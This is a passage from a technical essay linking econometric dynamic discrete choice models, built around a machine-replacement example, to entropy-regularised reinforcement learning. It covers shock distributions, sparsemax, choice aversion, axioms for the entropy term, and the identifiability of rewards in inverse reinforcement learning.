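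With a reference policy, equal scores leave every response at its starting probability, so in the earlier example of ten paraphrases and one distinct response, the paraphrases get a combined 91 per cent only if they already had it. The learned scores can still be wrong, because reward models that assume independence of irrelevant alternatives misrank responses when one kind has many near-duplicates, according to a 2023 result cited by Pitis. A nested logit that groups similar responses might fix this, but Pitis knows of no one who has developed it for this kind of training.

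### Penalties with no shocks behind them

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that a matching penalty exists whenever the shocks have a density that is positive everywhere and the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the values. They needed the penalty to analyse how players with noisy payoffs learn a game. They also showed that the converse fails, because some penalties match no shock distribution.

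In a population whose members have different shocks, improving option 2 draws some people away from option 1. If option 3 is attractive too, some of those people have already left for option 3, so fewer remain for option 2 to attract. A better option 3 therefore never increases the number who leave option 1 when option 2 improves. Hofbauer and Sandholm state this condition, and similar ones for larger sets of options, as restrictions on the signs of the derivatives of the choice probabilities. A convex penalty does not guarantee that these restrictions hold.

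Their counterexample is the penalty −Σ log π(a), which John Harsanyi had studied in 1973. Maximising average value minus this penalty gives π(a) = 1/(λ − v(a)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are four options, where option 1 is worth −20, option 4 is worth 0, and option 2 improves from −20 to −3. The probability of choosing option 1 then falls by about 0.00066 if option 3 is worth −20, and by about 0.00075 if option 3 is worth 0. No distribution of shocks can make this fall larger when option 3 is worth more.

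Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that no shock distribution matches this penalty when there are four or more options. With three options, the penalty satisfies all their sign conditions, so a matching distribution exists.

Shocks with a positive density everywhere, whether or not they are independent, cannot produce a sparse choice rule, which gives some actions zero probability, because every action sometimes gets a large enough shock to be chosen. Geist and colleagues mention a penalty that does produce one, ½(Σ π(a)² − 1), whose solution machine-learning researchers call sparsemax. For action values of 1, 0.5 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0. It can give a bad action zero probability because its slope, unlike that of the entropy penalty, stays finite as a probability approaches zero.

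Shocks with a limited range can give some actions a probability of zero. With two actions, the sparsemax penalty is −p(1 − p), which matches a difference in shocks that is uniform between −1 and 1. The operator would then replace 69 per cent of worn machines and no good ones. An econometrician has good reason to avoid such a model, since a single replacement of a good machine would again make the likelihood of the whole data set zero at these costs. A programmer may prefer it because the agent never takes clearly bad actions.

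### What sets Shannon entropy apart

With Shannon entropy, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, also singles out the Gumbel distribution in Yellott's theorem. Sparsemax lacks it. Raising the third value in the last example from 0 to 0.5 changes the odds of the first option over the second from 3:1 to 4:1. The nested logit has the property only within a group. With ζ = 0.5, adding the blue bus raises the odds of the car over the red bus from 1 to 1.41.

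To see why entropy is special, suppose the penalty is a sum of terms c(π(a)), one for each action. At an optimum with positive probabilities,

c′(π(a)) − c′(π(b)) = v(a) − v(b).

If the odds depend only on the right-hand side, then c′(p) − c′(q) must depend only on the ratio p/q. With three or more actions, p and q can vary separately, so c′(p) must equal σ log p plus a constant. The penalty is then −σH(π), up to a constant. With two actions, q must equal 1 − p, so the ratio determines both probabilities and the argument fails. Pitis credits the general result to 2015 work by Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki.

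Hofbauer and Sandholm reach the exponential without assuming a sum. Suppose each option a has a weight w(v(a)) that depends only on its own value, and its probability is its share of the total weight. If a rule comes from shocks or a smooth penalty, a small rise in v(b) lowers the probability of a by as much as the same rise in v(a) lowers that of b. For weights, this requires w′(v(a))/w(v(a)) to be the same for every option, whatever the values, so w must be exponential. A rule with weights proportional to v², for example, cannot come from shocks or such a penalty.

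A reference policy preserves the property as long as the ratio π₀(a)/π₀(b) does not depend on the menu. The log odds of a over b are then the difference in their values divided by σ, plus the log of that ratio. Pitis considers this practical because a designer can add or remove actions without recalibrating the rest.

Planning over time provides a different argument for the exponential. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, ask which ways of summarising an uncertain return allow a Bellman equation. They consider summaries of the form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]), where u is an increasing function and Z is the return. For an additive return, adding a certain reward must raise the summary by exactly the amount of that reward. With u(x) = x², an even chance of 1 or 3 has a summary of 2.24, but adding 10 to both outcomes raises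 it by only 9.81. Within this class, only the log-sum-exp family, which includes the ordinary average as a limit, meets this requirement.

The other surplus functions generally do not have that form, but this result does not rule them out. They combine the values of the actions within a state without changing the averaging over next states, and each still gives a valid Bellman equation.

Rosas and colleagues also write a Bellman equation with two parameters, one for the log-sum-exp over actions and one for a log-sum-exp over next states. As the second parameter goes to zero, the log-sum-exp over next states becomes an average, which gives the soft Bellman equation with a reference policy. When both parameters are 1, there is no discounting, the reference policy is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, the equation gives the choice probabilities of the 2008 trajectory method.

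## What the equivalence leaves undecided: the source of randomness, welfare and the true reward

We cannot tell from records of behaviour whether the operator of the machine gains anything from varying his choices. Kang points out that the Rust model and the entropy-regularised model are statistically indistinguishable in data on states, actions and next states. But they explain the variation in his choices differently, and so imply different levels of welfare for him. Both models also have the problem that many different rewards fit the same choices.

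### Four explanations for the same choices

For Rust, the shocks are part of the operator's utility, so an operator who uses a free slot in the workshop really is better off. The weak point is that every action needs a new shock in every period, even an action with no immediate consequences. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, give the example of a shopper who buys a tin of tuna and later decides how much to eat each day. The model adds a shock to the purchase as well as to the eating. They keep this assumption because the alternatives are worse. If only the eating carried shocks and the shopper knew them all in advance, the purchase would not be random. If the shopper learned about them gradually, the model would lose its simple formulas.

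An entropy-regularised agent values the randomness itself, but as a theory of people this has few defenders.

A third explanation is that information is costly, which is how Fosgerau and colleagues interpret the nested penalty. Rawat and Rust summarise a 2015 model of a single decision by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which an information cost based on ordinary entropy leads to the logit formula. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* extends this model to repeated decisions about a changing state. The resulting rule resembles the dynamic logit, but with a bias towards a default that does not depend on the current state. The two dynamic models fit choice data equally well but make different predictions.

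A one-period example shows why. Suppose half of all machines are worn. Replacing is worth 2 more than keeping if the machine is worn and 2 less if it is good. With σ = 1, the operator replaces 88 per cent of worn machines in both models. Now let replacement cost 0.5 more. In the logit, the share falls to 82 per cent. In the costly-information model, it falls to 75 per cent because the operator's default also moves away from replacing.

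Finally, the variation may come from mistakes. Rawat and Rust interpret Ramachandran and Amir's softmax of hard Q-values this way. Fudenberg and Strzalecki mention a related idea, that acting deliberately takes effort and a person who makes no effort chooses uniformly at random.

### Would a rule book help the operator?

With costs of 2 and 3 and σ = 1, the operator behaves the same way under several of these explanations, but his welfare differs. The figures are lifetime values starting from a good machine.

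| Source of the variation | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Shocks that are real utility | −10.59 |
| A taste for randomising | −10.59 |
| Effort to depart from a coin toss | −17.52 |
| Mistakes | −16.26 |

The figure for mistakes includes only the rewards, not the 5.67 that the shocks or the entropy contributed. The figure for effort is the soft value with log 2 subtracted in every period, because the effort deducted is the entropy of a fair coin toss minus the entropy of the actual policy.

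Suppose the company issues a rule book that tells the operator to keep every good machine and replace every worn one. Following it is worth −14.21. If the shocks are real, the rule book leaves the operator 3.62 worse off, because he can no longer respond to them. If they are mistakes, it leaves him 2.05 better off. If only a share of the 5.67 is real, the rule book helps when that share is below 36 per cent. An economist who uses the soft value function to measure welfare has therefore assumed, before looking at any data, that the shocks are entirely real.

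The figure of −16.26 applies to an operator who makes mistakes but plans as if he will enjoy them. If he foresees his mistakes and gets nothing from them, the observed frequencies imply a replacement price of 3.25 instead of 3, and welfare is −17.19. The cost of keeping a worn machine is still 2, so the ratio of the two costs is 1.62 under this explanation and 1.5 under Rust's. Invoices for both costs could therefore help distinguish the explanations, which is impossible from choices alone.

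An experiment could also help. The company could offer to draw the operator's actions at random, with the same frequencies as before. An operator with real shocks would give up as much as 5.67 to avoid this, while one who merely makes mistakes would not mind. Whether an operator with a taste for randomising would mind depends on whether a device's randomness counts as his own, which the entropy formula does not specify.

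### What another option is worth

Suppose a decision maker faces n identical options in every period, each with reward r. The soft Bellman equation becomes V = r + βV + σ log n, so

V = r/(1 − β) + σ log n/(1 − β).

With β = 0.9 and σ = 1, having two identical options instead of one adds 6.93 to lifetime value, and having ten adds 23.03. In the machine example, 23.03 is more than seven times the replacement cost.

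The formula gives the same gain when the options are copies, as with the red and blue buses. Suppose a dealer lists one replacement machine under ten brand names. Ten copies of an action count in the log-sum as one action worth log 10 more, so the effective price falls from 3 to 0.70. The predicted share of worn machines that the operator replaces rises from 55 to 87 per cent. V for a good machine rises from −10.59 to 0.68, although the rewards alone fall from −16.26 to −19.16. If the brand names are only labels, this welfare gain is an artefact of giving each label its own shock.

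The timing of decisions causes a subtler problem. Suppose an operator will receive one of two machines next month, worth 1 and 0 on arrival, and can pick one today or wait until then without penalty. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, choosing today is worth log(exp(0.9) + 1) = 1.24, while choosing next month is worth 0.9 × log(e + 1) = 1.18. The operator prefers to commit early because a choice brings a favourable shock, which is worth more today than next month. *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019) makes this objection to a specification of shocks that is common in empirical work. That specification can give the option of deciding later a negative value and bias the estimated parameters.

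### Choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that limited attention, errors in carrying out a decision and the effort of deciding are all reasons to dislike a longer menu. They subtract a penalty from the value of every future menu. For σ = 1, a menu of n options is worth

log Σ exp(Q(a)) − κ log n,

where κ measures aversion to choice. Choices within a menu still follow the logit, so one-period data cannot reveal κ. Choices between menus can. With κ = 0, the model is the usual dynamic logit and the decision maker welcomes every extra option. With κ = 1, n identical options are worth the same as one. In general, they add (1 − κ) log n/(1 − β) to lifetime value.

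Suppose a menu has one option, worth 0. A person with κ = 0.5 wants to add a second option if it is worth more than −0.88. With κ = 1 it must be worth more than 0, and with κ = 2 more than 1.10. κ also affects timing. In the two-machine example, a person with κ = 1 prefers to wait, because deciding today is worth 0.548 and deciding next month is worth 0.558. Fudenberg and Strzalecki think that people typically prefer to postpone decisions, and count this in favour of a positive κ.

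They also derive the model from conditions on behaviour, which shows what the usual logit assumes. Take two menus for tomorrow, A and B, and imagine offering all their options together. With κ = 0, the person prefers A today if the total probability of choosing something from A is higher than for B. With κ = 1, the person prefers A if the average probability per option is higher. Ten mediocre options can therefore beat one good option when κ = 0 but not when κ = 1.

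The penalty does not solve the brand-name problem. Both states of the machine still offer the same number of actions, so κ has no effect on behaviour, and the operator still replaces 87 per cent of worn machines. With κ = 1, listing the machine under ten names now lowers V, from −17.52 to −23.30. Because the penalty depends only on the number of options, it cannot distinguish a copy from a new option. The nested logit can make that distinction if the analyst knows which options belong together.

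### Deriving the entropy term from axioms

Pitis defends κ = 0 for artificial agents, not as a description of people. The argument starts from a conflict between the soft Bellman equation and expected utility theory, whose independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. A softmax over options worth 2, 1 and 0 has an average value of 1.575, but the soft Bellman equation assigns it 2.408. Dropping the extra 0.832 creates another problem, because giving the last two options to an agent that had only the first would lower its value from 2 to 1.575.

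Pitis's solution is to separate chance from choice. Independence applies to chance, meaning randomness in the environment while the agent follows a fixed, deterministic plan. Other principles apply when the agent selects an action, because an agent that can still change its mind may be better off than one that has an outcome imposed on it.

- **Expected utility.** Preferences over lotteries between deterministic plans satisfy the usual axioms, including independence.
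- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks two plans that start with the same action by the expected value of what follows.
- **Policy IIA.** The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values.
- **Value IIA.** An action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- **Monotonicity.** Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

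Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply the relation between Q and the value of the next state, but Pitis has to assume separately that it still holds when the agent will choose at random in that state. With three or more actions and discounting, the axioms hold exactly when the policy is a softmax and V solves the soft Bellman equation for some positive σ.

Policy IIA leads to the softmax, as in the argument about exponentials in the section on the Gumbel distribution, but it leaves the value of the menu open. The entropy term comes from Value IIA. Let f(p) be the value that a menu loses when an action of probability p disappears. A menu of two actions is then worth Q(1) + f(π(2)), and also Q(2) + f(π(1)). Since the softmax fixes Q(1) − Q(2), it follows that

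f(p) − f(1 − p) = σ log( p/(1 − p) ).

Many functions satisfy this equation. A menu of three actions adds another condition, because building it up in a different order must give the same total. Together with monotonicity, that leaves only

f(p) = −σ log(1 − p).

A menu containing only action 1 is worth Q(1). As the other actions are added one by one, the intermediate terms cancel, so the full menu is worth Q(1) − σ log π(1), which is the log-sum. For the values 2, 1 and 0 with σ = 1, removing the best option lowers the log-sum from 2.408 to 1.313. This loss of 1.095 equals −log(1 − 0.665) up to rounding, where 0.665 is the probability of choosing the best option from the full menu.

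Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the proof depends on it. Choice aversion can violate Value IIA even though the choices are still a softmax. With κ = 1, removing one of n equal options does not lower the value, whatever n is, although the option's probability is 1/n. The brand-name example shows when this violation is reasonable. If ten copies each have a probability of 0.1, Value IIA requires the removal of one copy to lower the value by 0.105, but the operator loses nothing when a duplicate label is removed.

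Given the other axioms, Value IIA is equivalent to requiring that the slope of V with respect to Q(a) equal π(a). In the Rust model this is the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem, but Pitis, whose model has no shocks, has to assume it. The proof therefore shows what follows if an agent values its own ability to choose, but not why an agent should value it. Pitis acknowledges this and adds that no set of axioms determines σ.

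### Many rewards behind the same choices

Whichever explanation is right, the analyst still has to infer the reward. The machine has four rewards, one for each combination of state and action, but the data contain only two independent choice probabilities. In general, the data leave as many rewards undetermined as there are states.

To see which rewards fit, take any function h of the state and define

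r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s')|s,a] − h(s).

Adding βh(s') − h(s) to the reward at each step, where s is the current state and s' the next, favours no plan over another. In the discounted sum, the terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only −h(s₀), which is the same for every plan. In the soft Bellman equation, V − h replaces V and Q − h replaces Q. This subtracts the same number from every action's value in a given state, so the softmax is unchanged. The argument uses only the shift property of the surplus function, so it holds for any shock distribution in Rust's general theorem.

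Two rewards that lead to the same policy can differ only by a deposit scheme. Each reward r, with its own V, satisfies σ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + βE[V(s')|s,a] − V(s). The left side is the same for both rewards, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves a difference of that form. As Belomestny and colleagues state the result, any function of the state can serve as V, and each choice gives a reward that fits the observed policy perfectly. They use least squares to select one of these rewards, which gives a unique answer but is no evidence that it is the true one.

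Choosing h = V gives the simplest case, r_h = σ log π, where the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed frequency, scaled by σ. The value function for this reward is zero in every state, so a worn machine appears to be no worse to own than a good one.

The next table shows four rewards that all imply the observed behaviour, with replacement probabilities of 0.144 for good machines and 0.553 for worn ones. The first is the true reward. Two follow the common practice in econometrics of setting the reward for one action to zero in every state, and the last is log π.

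| Reward | Keep G | Replace G | Keep W | Replace W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Replacing set to 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeping set to 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| log π | −0.16 | −1.94 | −0.81 | −0.59 |

The price of a replacement might rise by 1, a subsidy might halve it, or the supplier might start to deliver machines that are already worn. Solving the soft Bellman equation again for each case gives these predictions for the probability of replacing a worn machine.

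| Reward | Price up by 1 | Price halved | Worn machine delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.367 | 0.783 | 0.269 |
| Replacing set to 0 | 0.367 | 0.553 | 0.269 |
| Keeping set to 0 | 0.367 | 0.512 | 0.690 |
| log π | 0.367 | 0.631 | 0.553 |

All four rewards give the same prediction for the price increase, because adding a known amount to the reward leaves the deposit scheme intact. Their predictions for the subsidy differ, because halving a wrong number changes the reward by a different amount than halving the right one. If the reward for keeping the machine is set to zero, the analyst even predicts that cheaper machines will lead to fewer replacements.

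The faulty deliveries are the clearest case. Replacing a worn machine now gives a reward 1 lower than keeping it and brings no benefit, so under the true reward we should expect only unusual shocks to lead to a replacement. However, log π includes the benefit of having a good machine in the immediate reward for replacing, so the predicted behaviour does not change. For a general h, the log odds of keeping a worn machine are 1 + 0.9(h(W) − h(G)). An analyst who puts no restriction on h could therefore predict any probability between 0 and 1.

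### What it takes to find the true reward

The standard remedy, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar analysed in 2002, is to know the reward for one action in every state. Call that action a*. Then V satisfies

V(s) = r(s,a*) + β E[V(s')|s,a*] − σ log π(a*|s),

in which everything except V is known, and which has only one solution. If the operator's invoices show that a replacement costs 3 in either state, this equation reproduces the values of −10.59 and −11.94, and the soft Bellman equation then gives rewards of 0 and −2 for keeping.

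Kang calls this assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which is true of the model's fit but misleading about its predictions, as the table shows. Rawat and Rust rightly call the assumption "far from innocuous". In the faulty-deliveries case, setting the reward for replacement to zero did no harm only because the error was the same in both states, whereas setting the reward for keeping to zero produced a different error in each state.

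Evidence from real markets suggests that such errors are common. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) cite earlier work by Kalouptsidi on shipping. Prices of new and scrapped ships showed that entry costs and scrap values vary dramatically with the state of the market, so setting either to zero in every state would be wrong. They also re-examined a model in which American farmers choose each year whether to plant crops. The original study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They rejected that restriction after using farmland resale prices as a measure of the value function.

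Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that it is enough to know each state's average reward under some fixed policy, instead of the reward for a single action. An auxiliary dataset with recorded rewards could supply these averages.

The other main remedy is to observe people with the same reward in two environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the transitions or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of deposit schemes. The method fails if one scheme in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way,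 because behaviour in both environments would then stay the same.

The machine example passes this test. Once the supplier delivers only worn machines, both actions lead to the same future, so the log odds of keeping, 3 and 1, equal the difference in reward between keeping and replacing in each state. The old data then link the two states and determine all four rewards up to a common constant. Observing the response to a higher price would not have helped, because every reward function that fits the old data predicts the same response. A change in transitions can also be too narrow to identify every reward. If a company owns two permanently different kinds of machine and the worn deliveries affect only one kind, the rewards for the other remain ambiguous.

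Machine-learning researchers have also tried to learn h together with the reward. Adversarial IRL, introduced by Justin Fu and colleagues, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the algorithm's. The classifier's score is a reward plus a term with the form of a deposit scheme. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A reward learned this way let it develop a new crawl, while a competing method failed completely. But Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to recover the reward only if the reward does not depend on the action, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches its exact optimum. Most economic applications fail the first requirement, as does the machine, since replacing it costs more than keeping it.

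### Questions that do not need the true reward

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give conditions under which every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. Adding a known amount to payoffs always meets these conditions, and so does removing an action, provided the states and transitions stay the same. Changing payoffs proportionally, changing the transitions or giving one group the preferences of another generally does not. Correct restrictions on the form of the reward can make some of these predictions the same for every reward that fits, including many predictions about changes in market volatility.

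In the farming example, correcting the switching costs did not change the predicted long-run response of land use to crop returns. It did change the predicted response to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax, and even the direction of that response.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that a change in welfare can remain ambiguous even when the predicted change in behaviour does not. An analyst can still compare the values of two policies from the same starting point, because a deposit scheme shifts both by the same amount and so cancels. van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies with log π in place of the unknown reward. Their result requires the same transitions and discount factor as in the data.

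In the machine example, starting from a good machine, the rule book is worth −3.62 with log π as the reward, and never replacing is worth −7.41. The difference of 3.79 is the same as under the true costs, where the values are −14.21 and −18.00. The operator's own policy is worth −5.67 under log π, which is 2.05 less than the rule book. An analyst who knows the transitions and the discount factor can therefore calculate, in units of σ and without cost data, that switching to the rule book would raise rewards by 2.05 and remove 5.67 in shocks or entropy. To tell whether that 5.67 is a loss, the analyst must also know why the operator's choices vary.
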